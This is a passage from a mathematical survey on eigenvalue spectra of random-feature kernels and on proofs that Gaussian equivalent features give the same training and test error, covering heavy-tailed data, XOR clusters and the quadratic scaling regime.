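The bound requires only that the samples be independent, and allows any lengths. Unequal lengths change the limit without making the spectrum unpredictable.

In a neural network the lengths also affect the output of the activation, because the input to a neuron has variance Rᵢ². The centred absolute value activation has no linear part at any length, and its output has variance proportional to Rᵢ², so the bulk of Φ consists of the values Rᵢ² instead of 1. With half as many samples as neurons and the two-valued R² above, the eigenvalues of K have variance 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14, compared with 0.5 under the Marchenko–Pastur law.

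Dividing every sample by its length removes this effect, and Fan and Wang did this with their photographs. It also discards the length, which matters if the labels depend on it.

### Test error with a random scale

A change in the eigenvalues affects anything computed from the inverse of a covariance matrix, such as the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given expected return. *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs* (El Karoui, 2010) showed that for Gaussian returns, an investor who estimates the covariance matrix from n days of data on d assets will estimate this minimum variance at about 1 − d/n times its true value. With 100 assets and 250 days, that is about 60 per cent. The underestimate is worse for elliptical returns with the same mean and covariance.

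In 2023 Urte Adomaityte, Gabriele Sicuro and Pierpaolo Vivo analysed the test error of classifiers trained on two clusters of elliptical data, in *Classification of Heavy-Tailed Features in High Dimensions*. Their formulas cover general convex losses and penalties, and they involve the whole distribution of the scale, so covariance alone does not fix the error. Regression shows the effect most simply. Suppose the labels are a linear function of the samples plus Gaussian noise of variance v, and the true coefficients are Gaussian with variance 1. With the best ridge penalty, the mean squared error V of each estimated coefficient solves

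V + (n/d) E[R²V/(v + R²V)] = 1.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) uses a special case of this equation, taken from later work by Adomaityte and others. The expectation measures how much the model learns from an average sample. The quantity being averaged is concave in R², so for a given covariance, variation in the scale raises V. Since E[R²] = 1, V is also the test error before label noise. With two samples per dimension and v = 0.25, V is 0.175 for Gaussian data and 0.227 when R² is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, an increase of almost 30 per cent. Long samples do not make up for short ones, because extra length helps less and less once the signal is large compared with the label noise.

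### Entries with infinite variance

Takanami and colleagues studied a different kind of heavy tail, in which the entries of each sample are independent but have infinite variance. The entries share no common scale, but sample lengths still vary because a few huge entries dominate each sample. The squared length, suitably normalised, converges to a random variable instead of a constant.

They considered linear regression in which n and d grow together, with a strongly convex penalty and either the squared loss or a Lipschitz convex loss. The data entries have tails P(|x| > t) ≈ Ct^(−α) for large t, with 0 < α < 2. Using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise formulas without a rigorous proof, they found that the test error depends on the distribution of the entries only through α and C. In their simulations with 256 dimensions, Student-t, Pareto and α-stable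 entries with the same α and C all matched the formula's test error.

Infinite-variance data therefore have their own universality class, in which the α-stable distribution replaces the Gaussian, as Jung and colleagues found for infinite-variance weights. Every light-tailed distribution with the same mean and variance belongs to the Gaussian class. With Gaussian data, each sample has a tiny influence on any one coefficient, and the total influence is the same for every coefficient in the limit. With infinite-variance data, a few samples with extreme entries dominate, and those samples differ from one coefficient to the next. The formula therefore involves a probability distribution over random functions, whereas the Gaussian theory involves only a few numbers.

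As the number of samples per dimension grows, the median test error falls like (n/d)^(−1/α), compared with (n/d)^(−1/2) for Gaussian data. Halving the median error therefore takes twice as much data when α = 1, and four times as much when the data are Gaussian. Extreme entries in the training data are very informative about the coefficients they multiply. But a new sample may have an extreme entry in a coordinate whose coefficient the model has estimated poorly, so the chance of an error above a fixed threshold falls only like d/n, while for Gaussian data it falls exponentially in n/d.

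Takanami and colleagues also compared independent entries with elliptical data that have the same distribution of lengths. With the best predictor for each, independent entries always give the smaller coefficient error, because their large values fall on different coordinates in different samples, while elliptical data concentrate them in a few samples. The gap disappears to leading order when n/d is large. These results concern linear regression on the raw data, and a random feature network with such inputs would need its own analysis.

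### Clusters that a linear model cannot separate

Even when the linear formula gives the correct bulk, it can miss the eigenvectors that carry the labels. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an XOR dataset, which has four equal clusters, at the two ends of each of two perpendicular axes. The label is +1 for clusters on the first axis and −1 for those on the second. Each cluster mean has length μ/√d, and the noise around it is Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so μ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Both classes have mean zero, and no linear function of the input separates them.

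Two samples from the same axis have an average inner product of μ²/d if they come from the same end and −μ²/d if they come from opposite ends. Samples from different axes average zero. The linear part of Φ therefore has eigenvectors that tell the two ends of each axis apart, and these are orthogonal to the label vector. Squaring turns both μ²/d and −μ²/d into μ⁴/d², so the quadratic part of Φ groups the two ends together. Each class contains n/2 samples, which gives the label direction a strength of

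ζ₂²μ⁴n/(2d²).

If n is proportional to d and μ is fixed, this is of order 1/d and vanishes. It stays of order 1 if μ² grows like √n or n grows like d².

The linear equivalent, Y_lin in the earlier notation, keeps only the first Hermite coefficient and treats everything else as independent noise, so it cannot represent this effect. Cranston and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic equivalent. Write xᵢ as a cluster mean plus noise zᵢ, and let gᵣ be the component of the weight vector wᵣ along the axis of that cluster. The input to neuron r is wᵣ·zᵢ ± μgᵣ/√d. A second-order Taylor expansion, with the derivatives of σ replaced by their averages, gives

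σ(wᵣ·xᵢ) ≈ σ(wᵣ·zᵢ) ± bμgᵣ/√d + (ζ₂/√2)μ²gᵣ²/d.

The first term determines the bulk, the second distinguishes the ends of an axis, and the third depends only on the axis and therefore on the label. They proved that, in the proportional regime and as long as μ grows no faster than n^(1/4), the operator norm of the error in the feature matrix tends to zero, so the approximation also holds for individual eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

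They used this approximation, and a separate quadratic one for many samples, to find when K has an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector aligns with the labels.

| Setting | Samples | Signal μ² | Weights | Label-aligned outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | n ∼ d | fixed | random | never |
| strong signal | n ∼ d | grows like √n | random | yes, above a threshold |
| spiked weights | n ∼ d | fixed | random plus one strong direction | yes, above a threshold |
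| many samples | n ∼ d² | fixed | random | yes, above a threshold |

Each "yes" requires ζ₂ ≠ 0. Centred tanh has ζ₂ = 0, so it never produces a label-aligned outlier. In the first three settings the bulk is the same as for pure Gaussian noise, so a histogram of the eigenvalues would not reveal a problem in any of them.

The baseline simulation used ReLU, 5,000 samples, 15,000 dimensions, 15,000 neurons and μ² = 36. The two leading eigenvectors arranged the samples in four clouds that no straight line could divide by label, and the strength of the label direction was 0.003. When μ² was raised to 1,225, that strength rose to 3.9 and two more outliers appeared, one of which had an eigenvector that separated the classes. The two eigenvalues from the linear part were then 153.9 and 153.1, close to the value of about 150 predicted by the formula b²μ²n/(2d).

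At this signal strength, two samples from the same cluster had an average inner product of only 0.08, so they were still nearly orthogonal, but the bound on ‖X‖ failed. With tanh, 5,000 samples and μ² = 625, only the two large linear eigenvalues left the bulk, and the classes stayed mixed.

Some outliers have nothing to do with the labels. When the data are pure noise, the quadratic part adds two rank-one terms to Φ, each of strength about ζ₂²n/d. One comes from the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)², and the other from small differences in length between the samples. Cranston and colleagues showed that these terms cannot produce outliers of K if ζ₂² ≤ b², which holds for ReLU. Otherwise, a term produces an outlier only if it is strong enough. When b = 0, each term raises one eigenvalue of Φ from 1 to about 1 + ζ₂²n/d, and K has a matching outlier only if that eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(n/N). Jinho Baik,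 Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché discovered this kind of threshold in 2005. In a test with centred and scaled cosine activations, 6,000 samples, 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, the threshold was 3.45. The eigenvalue of Φ is about 2.8 for cos(2t) and 5.0 for cos(1.5t), and two outliers appeared only for cos(1.5t).

In the setting with spiked weights, Cranston and colleagues added to W a rank-one matrix that makes every neuron respond more strongly to the sum of a sample's coordinates. One of the two XOR axes lies along that direction, so the sum is ±μ plus noise for one class and pure noise for the other. The squared sum therefore distinguishes the classes, and the spiked weights amplify it. The largest eigenvalue of K then grows without limit but carries no label information. After projecting out the direction of these sums, they found an outlier aligned with the labels. With 8,000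 samples, 8,000 neurons, 4,000 dimensions and μ² = 36, the second eigenvector of the projected kernel separated the classes.

They also took the first layer of a 20-layer network after 50 training steps on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, and fed it XOR data with μ² = 36. The fourth eigenvector of K aligned almost perfectly with the XOR labels, which the network had never seen. The sum of an image's coordinates is its overall brightness, so a layer that had learned to respond to brightness would produce this alignment.

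Methods that use distances between samples do no better in the baseline setting. Spectral clustering groups samples by the leading eigenvectors of a normalised kernel. Cranston and colleagues proved that when the kernel is a smooth function of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² and μ² > 2√(d/n), the normalised kernel has two isolated eigenvalues. Neither of the corresponding eigenvectors aligns with the labels.

### When the number of samples grows like d²

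Gaussian samples in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal however many there are, since a typical inner product is about 1/√d. The linear formula fails anyway once n reaches the order of d², because small errors in n² entries add up. The quadratic term of Φ has off-diagonal entries ζ₂²(xᵢ·xⱼ)². Their average only creates an outlier, and their variance is 2ζ₂⁴/d². The squared Frobenius norm of the varying part, divided by n, is therefore about

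2ζ₂⁴n/d².

The quadratic term contributes n/d², which vanishes in the proportional regime but not when n is proportional to d². Fan and Wang's condition that ε·n^(1/4) tend to zero fails there too, since ε is at least of order 1/√d. The cubic term contributes n/d³, which is still negligible at that sample size.

In the linear term, XᵀX has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, a vanishing fraction of n. In the quadratic regime, these eigenvalues are outliers of size about n/d, and the linear term no longer contributes to the bulk.

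The quadratic term takes its place. (xᵢ·xⱼ)² is an inner product between two longer vectors, whose entries are the products of pairs of coordinates of xᵢ and of xⱼ. There are D = d(d + 1)/2 distinct products, so the samples behave like data in D dimensions, and n/D stays fixed as a new proportional ratio. For XOR data with fixed μ and a width proportional to n, Cranston and colleagues proved that the bulk of K approaches

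MP(n/N) ⊠ ((1 − b² − ζ₂²) + ζ₂² MP(n/D)).

This resembles Fan and Wang's formula for one layer, with the quadratic coefficient in place of the linear one. It describes K after a projection that removes the outliers from the mean, the linear part and some uninformative quadratic directions.

They simulated ReLU with 15,000 samples, 150 dimensions and 20,000 neurons. For these sizes the formula gives a bulk variance of 0.125, compared with 0.053 without the quadratic term. With μ² = 6.25, one eigenvalue of the projected kernel separated from the bulk, and its eigenvector matched the labels. The label direction has strength 3.0, about a thousand times that in the baseline simulation, although the signal is weaker here. In the infinite-width kernel Φ, the label-aligned outlier exists when μ⁴/4 exceeds √(D/n), which for these sizes requires μ² above about 1.9.

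Counting the products suggests why the bulk should not depend on the distribution of the data entries. Suppose the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Of the D products, d(d − 1)/2 involve two different coordinates, and each of these has variance 1/d² whatever the distribution. Only the d squares have a variance that depends on the fourth moment. They make up 1.3 per cent of the products when d = 150, and a smaller share as d grows, so the fourth moment can move a few eigenvalues but not the bulk.

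Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, proved universality of this kind for the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The width N grows in proportion to d, and the number of samples n grows in proportion to dN, the number of hidden weights. In CIFAR-10, the random errors persisted because the data share a direction, but at this scale they matter even without one. Each error is the product of an inner product of order 1/√d and a random deviation of order 1/√N, so its size is about 1/√(dN). Together, the errors contribute a term of order n/(dN) to the mean squared shift of the eigenvalues, and this term does not vanish. The conjugate kernel has rank at most N, which is of order √n, so it does not affect the bulk of the spectrum.

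The entries of a sample's gradient with respect to the dN hidden weights are the products of each coordinate of xᵢ with each value aᵣσ′(wᵣ·xᵢ). Benigni and Paquette split σ′ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder, and showed that the remainder acts like independent noise. Given W and the output weights, the gradients are independent vectors, and the limiting eigenvalue distribution is a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law determined by the ratio n/(dN) and the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix.

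If the output weights are ±1, those eigenvalues have the form 2ζ₂²χ + β², where β² = τ − b² − 2ζ₂² and χ is a random variable with mean 1. The distribution of χ comes from sums of two eigenvalues of the d × d matrix WᵀW/d. The sums arise because the linear part of σ′ makes the gradient depend on products of two coordinates of the sample, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. The mean of the covariance eigenvalues is 2ζ₂² + β² = τ − b², the same number that multiplies the identity in the proportional regime. A distribution around this number therefore replaces the constant shift of every eigenvalue in that regime.

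The data entries need only be independent, with mean 0, equal variance and a finite fourth moment, and the samples must have nearly equal length. The limiting distribution depends on the data only through the variance. The weights must be Gaussian, and the derivative of the activation must be continuous, which excludes ReLU. If n exceeds dN, the network has fewer weights than training samples, so the limiting distribution has a mass of at least 1 − dN/n at zero.

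## How is it proved that Gaussian features give the same training and test error?

Replacing the nonlinear features with a linear part plus independent noise preserves the bulk of K's spectrum. For ridge regression, this provides much of what is needed to compute the errors, because the resolvent gives the trained weights directly. Other losses have no such formula. For example, classifiers often use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)) for a label y = ±1 and a score s, and the weights that minimise it solve a nonlinear system of equations.

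### Spectrum, score and error

The squared loss depends only on the length of the vector of residuals, so rotating that vector doesn't change it. Other losses also depend on how the error is spread across samples. Under the loss |s − y|, the residuals (1, 0) give a total loss of 1, but the residuals (0.71, 0.71), which have about the same length, give about 1.41. So under any loss except the squared loss, two datasets can have different training errors even if their kernels have the same eigenvalues and their labels line up in the same way with the eigenvectors.

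Gaussian features can match the nonlinear ones in three respects.

| What matches | Precise meaning | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| spectrum | K has the same limiting eigenvalue distribution | the ridge training error on random labels |
| score | for weights chosen in advance, the score of a new sample has the same distribution | the test error of those weights |
| error | the minimised training objective and the test error of the minimiser have the same limits | the performance of the trained network |

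Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, point out that their theorem about scores and the earlier results from random matrix theory do not imply each other. Matching scores do not by themselves prove that the training and test errors match, because training chooses the weights after seeing the data, and the two kinds of features lead to different trained weights.

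### The Gaussian equivalent features

Let v = σ(Wx) be the feature vector of a sample x, so that its score is s = a·v/√N. The Gaussian equivalent model replaces v with

ṽ = μ₀1 + μ₁Wx + μ₂z,

where 1 is the vector of ones and z is a vector of N independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for each sample. The constants μ₀ and μ₁ are the Hermite coefficients ζ₀ and ζ₁, and

μ₂ = √(E[σ(ξ)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²)

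collects everything from the quadratic part upwards. For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and μ₁ = 0.5. The mean square is 0.5, so μ₂ = √(0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25) ≈ 0.301. For tanh the constants are 0, 0.606 and 0.166.

Both models use the same labels. The label depends on x, and the Gaussian features ṽ contain the same x through Wx, so they keep their linear relationship with the label.

Several groups had derived error formulas by replacing the features with Gaussian ones before anyone had proved that this was valid for general losses. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari proved the ridge regression case in 2019. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it for a wide class of convex losses.

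### The theorem of Hu and Lu

The network minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(a·vᵢ/√N; yᵢ) + Σᵣ h(aᵣ),

where ℓ is the loss and h is a penalty on each output weight. Let T be the minimum for the nonlinear features and T̃ the minimum for the Gaussian ones. Both add up about n terms, so T/N and T̃/N stay of order 1. Hu and Lu show that for any number c, any ε between 0 and 1, and N ≥ 1/ε²,

P(|T/N − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ P(|T̃/N − c| ≥ ε) + (power of log N)/(ε√N),

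and that the same inequality holds with T and T̃ exchanged. If one of the two training errors converges to c, so does the other.

In the table of assumptions, g = √d·x is the sample rescaled so that its entries have variance 1, and β is a fixed vector of length 1.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The entries of g are independent standard Gaussian variables | The inputs to the hidden units are jointly Gaussian, so subtracting one unit's direction from g makes the other units independent of it |
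| The weights W are independent Gaussian variables | The weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, W/√d has bounded norm, and no trained output weight becomes very large |
| n, d and N grow in proportion | There are about N samples to exchange, and each one has an influence of order 1/N |
| The label is a function of β·g that grows no faster than a polynomial | Each label adds only one Gaussian variable to the problem |
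| σ is odd, with three bounded derivatives | Every hidden unit has mean output zero, and σ has no quadratic part |
| ℓ is convex in the score and has a third derivative | A quadratic function approximates the training objective near its minimum |
| h is strongly convex, with a bounded third derivative | The minimiser is unique, and removing one sample barely moves it |

The proportional regime matters for the conclusion as well as the proof, since *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) concerns non-universal behaviour of random features in the quadratic regime.

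The assumption of an odd activation excludes ReLU. Just as the quadratic part of σ can create an outlier in Φ, a nonzero ζ₂ adds an eigenvalue of about ζ₂²N/d, along the vector of ones, to the covariance matrix of the hidden units. For ReLU with N = 3d this eigenvalue is about 0.24, while μ₂² is only 0.09. It arises because longer samples produce larger outputs in all the hidden units, an effect the Gaussian features do not include. The eigenvalue matters only if the trained weights have a large component along the vector of ones. Every ReLU unit has mean output 0.399, so such a component would also shift every score by a large constant, and fitting the labels therefore keeps the component small.

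Hu and Lu expect the equivalence to hold for ReLU too, and their simulations support this. They used 200 input dimensions and 600 samples, varied the width, and averaged over 100 trials. One experiment was ridge regression with ReLU and linear labels, and the other was classification with tanh, the logistic loss and labels equal to the sign of β·g. In both, the two models had very similar training and test errors even at this size, and the errors matched the theoretical curves for the Gaussian model.

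Other assumptions also seem to be made for convenience. Extending the proof to sub-gaussian weights would require only more general concentration inequalities. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), has a kink, but smoothing it over a width δ changes the training error by at most a constant times δ.

### Exchanging one sample at a time

The proof applies the Lindeberg exchange to whole samples because the entries of a feature vector depend on one another and cannot be exchanged separately. Let Tₖ be the minimum when the first k samples have Gaussian features and the rest have nonlinear ones. Then T₀ = T and Tₙ = T̃, so n exchanges turn T into T̃.

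A single sample changes the minimum by order 1, and therefore T/N by order 1/N. Adding up n such changes gives a bound of order 1, which is useless. So the proof has to show that a Gaussian sample and a nonlinear one have nearly the same average effect.

To compare them, remove sample k altogether. Let T₋ₖ be the minimum without it, a₋ₖ the weights that attain this minimum, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the objective at a₋ₖ. Now put back a sample with feature vector v and label y. Under a₋ₖ its score is s₀ = a₋ₖ·v/√N. Moving the score to another value s requires changing the weights, which worsens the fit to the other samples. In the quadratic approximation, the cheapest such change costs (s − s₀)²/(2γ), where γ = vᵀH⁻¹v/N. The minimum therefore rises to about

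T₋ₖ + min over s of [ℓ(s; y) + (s − s₀)²/(2γ)].

This reduces a problem with N unknown weights to one with a single unknown score. For the squared loss ½(s − y)², the increase is (y − s₀)²/(2(1 + γ)), and γ appears in the same way as δ did when Louart and colleagues left out a neuron.

The minimizing s is approximately the sample's score after training, and it is not Gaussian even when s₀ is. For the logistic loss with y = 1 and γ = 5, left-out scores s₀ of −2, 0 and 2 become training scores of about 0.22, 1.18 and 2.41, so training compresses the lower half of the distribution more than the upper half. Hu and Lu plotted histograms of the training scores for 600 input dimensions, 900 hidden units and 1,800 samples. These were visibly non-Gaussian, and the difference grew as the ridge penalty shrank. The proof therefore cannot treat the training scores as Gaussian, and it uses s₀ instead because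 a₋ₖ is independent of sample k.

The quadratic form γ concentrates around the same value for both kinds of features because their covariances are nearly equal. So the two increases differ on average only if the joint distribution of s₀ and the label differs between nonlinear and Gaussian features.

The proof tracks the average of F(Tₖ/N) for a smooth function F. Leaving out powers of log N, the errors are as follows.

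| Source of error | Change in F(T/N) per exchange | After n exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| quadratic approximation of the objective | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| using one value of γ for all samples | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| treating s₀ as Gaussian | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| second-order term in the expansion of F | N^(−2) | N^(−1) |

In the first three rows, the minimum changes by order N^(−1/2), and dividing the minimum by N reduces the change to order N^(−3/2). To turn this into a statement about probabilities, Hu and Lu choose F to rise from 0 to 1 as the distance from c grows from ε to 2ε. The slope of F is of order 1/ε, which accounts for the factor 1/(ε√N) in the theorem.

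The powers of log N in the proof are large. One step bounds the mean square of the largest trained weight by (log N)^(7+4K), where K is at least 1. With K = 1 and N = 1,000, this bound is about 1.7 billion. So the theorem proves the limit but gives no guarantee at the widths used in the simulations.

### A central limit theorem for the score

The remaining step is to show that s₀ is nearly Gaussian for fixed weights a. This cannot hold for every a. If a single weight is √N and the others are zero, the score is σ(w₁·x), which for tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The bound must therefore depend on the largest weight.

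Hu and Lu use Stein's method. A standard Gaussian variable Z satisfies E[ψ′(Z) − Zψ(Z)] = 0 for every well-behaved function ψ. Conversely, to compare the average of a test function under the distributions of S and Z, one can choose ψ so that the difference equals E[ψ′(S) − Sψ(S)]. Let ν² be the variance of the score under the Gaussian features, and let S = (1/(ν√N)) Σᵣ aᵣvᵣ be the standardised score. The argument then takes four steps:

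1. For each hidden unit r, subtract from g its component along wᵣ and recompute the outputs of the other units. The sum of these outputs, weighted as in S, is S − δᵣ for some small δᵣ. Because g is Gaussian, S − δᵣ is independent of vᵣ.
2. The output vᵣ has mean zero, so E[vᵣψ(S − δᵣ)] = 0. A Taylor expansion then gives E[vᵣψ(S)] ≈ E[vᵣδᵣψ′(S)].
3. Multiply by aᵣ/(ν√N) and add up over the units. This gives E[Sψ(S)] ≈ E[χψ′(S)], where χ = (1/(ν√N)) Σᵣ aᵣvᵣδᵣ.
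4. Show that χ is close to 1. Its mean is the variance of the nonlinear score divided by the variance of the Gaussian one. Its fluctuations are small by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of g by the mean squared length of its gradient.

For bounded test functions with bounded slope, the error is at most of order

(1 + κ⁴) maxᵣ|aᵣ| / (μ₂²√N),

again up to powers of log N, where κ/√N bounds the inner products between the normalised weight vectors wᵣ/√d. For random weights κ is itself at most a power of log N. If all the output weights are of order 1, the error is of order 1/√N, and if one of them is √N the bound is of order 1, as the tanh example requires. The factor μ₂² is about 0.027 for tanh, so the bound is weakest for nearly linear activations. This is a feature of the method, since a linear activation applied to Gaussian data gives an exactly Gaussian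 score.

The label depends on one more variable, β·g. Fixing β·g at t shifts the input to each hidden unit by a small amount, t(wᵣ·β)/√d. Together, these shifts change the mean score in proportion to t. The rest of the score's variation comes from the part of g orthogonal to β and is Gaussian in the limit, so the score and β·g are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

The theorem applies to a₋ₖ only if none of its entries is large, a condition Hu and Lu describe as nontrivial to prove. They show that, with high probability over W, the largest weight across all the intermediate problems grows no faster than a power of log N.

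### From the training error to the test error

A new sample is independent of the trained weights, so the central limit theorem applies to its score. For given weights a, the test error then depends on only two numbers, the variance ν² of the score and its covariance ω with β·g:

ν² = aᵀCa/N, with C = μ₁²WWᵀ/d + μ₂²I, and ω = μ₁ aᵀWβ/√(dN).

If the label is β·g and the prediction is the score, the mean squared error is 1 − 2ω + ν². If the label is the sign of β·g and the prediction is the sign of the score, the network misclassifies a fraction arccos(ω/ν)/π of new samples, or about 20 per cent when ω/ν = 0.8.

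It remains to show that the two trained weight vectors lead to the same ν² and ω, although the vectors themselves differ. Hu and Lu add a small term τaᵀCa to the training objective. Let T(τ) be the new minimum. The original minimiser a is still available in the new problem, where it costs T(0) + τaᵀCa, so T(τ) cannot exceed this. Applying the inequality to τ and to −τ gives, for τ > 0,

(T(τ) − T(0))/(Nτ) ≤ ν² ≤ (T(0) − T(−τ))/(Nτ).

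For example, with one weight a, the minimum of (a − 1)² + a² + τa² is 1 − 1/(2 + τ). Using τ = ±0.1, the inequalities bound a² at the τ = 0 minimizer between 0.238 and 0.263, and its true value is 0.25.

The theorem on training errors also holds with the added term, so T(τ)/N has the same limit for both kinds of features at every small τ. If that limit is differentiable at τ = 0, the two bounds converge to the same value, and ν² has the same limit in both models. Adding a second term, proportional to ω, gives the same result for the covariance. For negative τ the added term is concave, but the strongly convex penalty keeps the objective convex when |τ| is small.

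The extra assumption is that the limit exists and is differentiable. This assumption concerns only the Gaussian model, and there are methods for checking it there. When the prediction is the sign of the score, the test error is discontinuous in the score, and smoothing the jump slows the convergence rate in the central limit theorem from N^(−1/2) to N^(−1/8).

### Proofs with weaker assumptions

Before Hu and Lu, Goldt and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for the score that allows more general hidden weights. Their inputs come from a generator σ(Ag), where g is Gaussian and the rows of A have length 1. A need not be random and may come from training. Its rows may be correlated as long as the fourth powers of their pairwise inner products add up to much less than √N. A group of m strongly correlated rows contributes about m² to this sum, so m must stay well below N^(1/4), which is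 10 when N is 10,000. Hu and Lu's version requires every pairwise inner product to be smaller than about N^(−3/8).

The output weights must avoid a few directions that depend on A and σ. For random A and an activation with ζ₂ ≠ 0, the direction to avoid is the vector of ones, which agrees with the eigenvalue calculated above for ReLU.

The theorem treats the output weights as given. This is enough for one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh sample at every step, so the current weights are always independent of the next sample. For this kind of training, Goldt and colleagues derived equations for the test error that depend on the generator only through two covariance matrices. They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for weights that minimise a training error.

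Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed the convexity requirement. They assume directly that the score is asymptotically Gaussian for every weight vector that training is allowed to choose, and call a set of such vectors a domain of Gaussianity. If the features are also sub-gaussian in these directions, and the loss and penalty satisfy mild smoothness conditions, the minimum of the training objective has the same limit as with Gaussian features.

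The assumption is close to necessary. Suppose the features are random signs, the weight vector has length 1, and the loss for a score s is the distance from |s| to 1, capped at 1. Putting all the weight on one feature gives every sample a score of ±1, so the loss is zero. With Gaussian features and enough samples per feature, no weight vector gets close to zero loss.

Hu and Lu control how far the minimiser moves in each exchange, which requires strong convexity. With a non-convex loss, a small change in the data can make the minimiser jump to a distant point, although the minimum value barely changes. Saeed and Montanari therefore track only the minimum value. They replace it with a smooth approximation, an average over many weight vectors in which those with low loss count most. They also exchange all the samples at once, along the path sin(t)·(nonlinear features) + cos(t)·(Gaussian features)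 from t = 0 to π/2, and show that the smoothed minimum hardly changes along the way.

For random features, their result requires σ to have three bounded derivatives and mean zero under a Gaussian input, but σ need not be odd. The Gaussian features have the exact covariance of the nonlinear ones instead of the linear formula C. In the scaling used above, the largest output weight may be as large as N^(1/2−α) for any fixed α > 0, which is a much weaker condition than a bound by a power of log N. But their training problem imposes this bound as a constraint, whereas Hu and Lu prove that the trained weights satisfy their bound.

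The constraint is unnecessary in some cases. When the network has more features than samples by a fixed factor, many weight vectors produce the same training scores. Saeed and Montanari show that if one minimiser has bounded length, another has no large entries. The training error therefore tends to zero for nonlinear features exactly when it does for Gaussian ones.

Proving that the test errors match requires further conditions. A convex loss with a strongly convex penalty is enough, provided that the errors of the Gaussian model converge. A differentiable limit for the perturbed Gaussian problem is also enough, as in Hu and Lu's proof. For networks that fit the training data perfectly, the theorem concerns the smallest test error among all the near-perfect fits, and gradient descent may find a fit with a larger test error.

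They tested a non-convex case by fitting tanh(s) to the labels under the squared loss, with 200 samples, 100 input dimensions and a varying number of random features. The training and test errors, averaged over 100 runs, closely matched those of the Gaussian model. They also proved a version for neural tangent features, where the number of samples grows like d². That theorem does not cover tanh because it requires σ to have no linear or quadratic part, but tanh still matched the Gaussian model in their simulation of this setting.

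*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to data with several classes. Each class has its own mean and covariance, and the Gaussian model is a mixture with one component per class. The score must be asymptotically Gaussian within each class. The label may depend on the class in any way, which covers the XOR labels of the previous section.

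Dandi and colleagues prove the condition on the score for random features of Gaussian mixtures whose means have bounded length in the scaling of g. A class mean m adds the constant wᵣ·m/√d to the input of unit r. They treat this constant as part of the activation function, so each unit has a slightly different activation function in each class, and the earlier central limit theorems still apply.

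They also tested data that the theorem doesn't cover. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network, which produces images of a requested class, on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and passed its images through 1,176 random tanh features. For both ridge and logistic regression, the errors were extremely close to those for a mixture of ten Gaussians with the same means and covariances.

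For networks with several random layers, the natural Gaussian model applies the replacement once per layer. For two layers with an odd activation, the features become μ₁W₂(μ₁W₁x + μ₂z₁)/√N₁ + μ₂z₂, where N₁ is the width of the first layer and both activations have mean square 1. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder et al., 2023) extended the universality of the errors to deep random features.

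A single Gaussian can sometimes replace a mixture. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) gives conditions on the target weights, the analogue of β, under which the training and test errors do not depend on the class means. When all classes have the same covariance, even a small correlation between the target weights and the class means makes the errors differ from those for a single Gaussian.

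## When does the Gaussian replacement predict the wrong error?

Proofs of Gaussian equivalence require the score of a new sample to be close to Gaussian. It usually is, because it is a weighted sum of many feature values. But training puts extra weight on directions that predict the labels, and if the features are not Gaussian along such a direction, the score is not Gaussian either. This can happen even when the data are light-tailed and nearly orthogonal, and in the simplest example the inputs themselves are Gaussian.

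### Fitting a function of one direction

Let g be an input with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The features are the D = d(d + 1)/2 quadratic Hermite polynomials of g, which are (gᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and gᵢgⱼ for each pair. They have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian replacement consists of D independent standard Gaussian variables.

Any weighted sum of these features has the form (gᵀBg − tr B)/√2 for a symmetric d × d matrix B. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of B, it becomes

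Σₖ bₖ(Gₖ² − 1)/√2,

where the bₖ are the eigenvalues of B and the Gₖ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Suppose the variance Σₖ bₖ² is 1. The fourth moment is then 3 + 12 Σₖ bₖ⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable. If every eigenvalue is small, the sum has many small terms and is nearly Gaussian. If one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are zero, the fourth moment is 15.

Garrett Wen and colleagues compare two targets of this kind in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. One is a random quadratic polynomial, whose matrix B has eigenvalues of at most about 2/√d, so its fourth moment is about 3 + 24/d. The other is h₂(u·g) for a fixed unit vector u, and its matrix has the single nonzero eigenvalue 1. They fit each target by ridge regression with a number of samples proportional to d². In both cases the fitted coefficients are α times the true ones plus a remainder,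 and the matrix of the remainder has only small eigenvalues. For the second target, the score of a new sample is therefore approximately

α(G² − 1)/√2 + τG′,

where G = u·g, τ is the length of the remainder, and G′ is an independent standard Gaussian variable.

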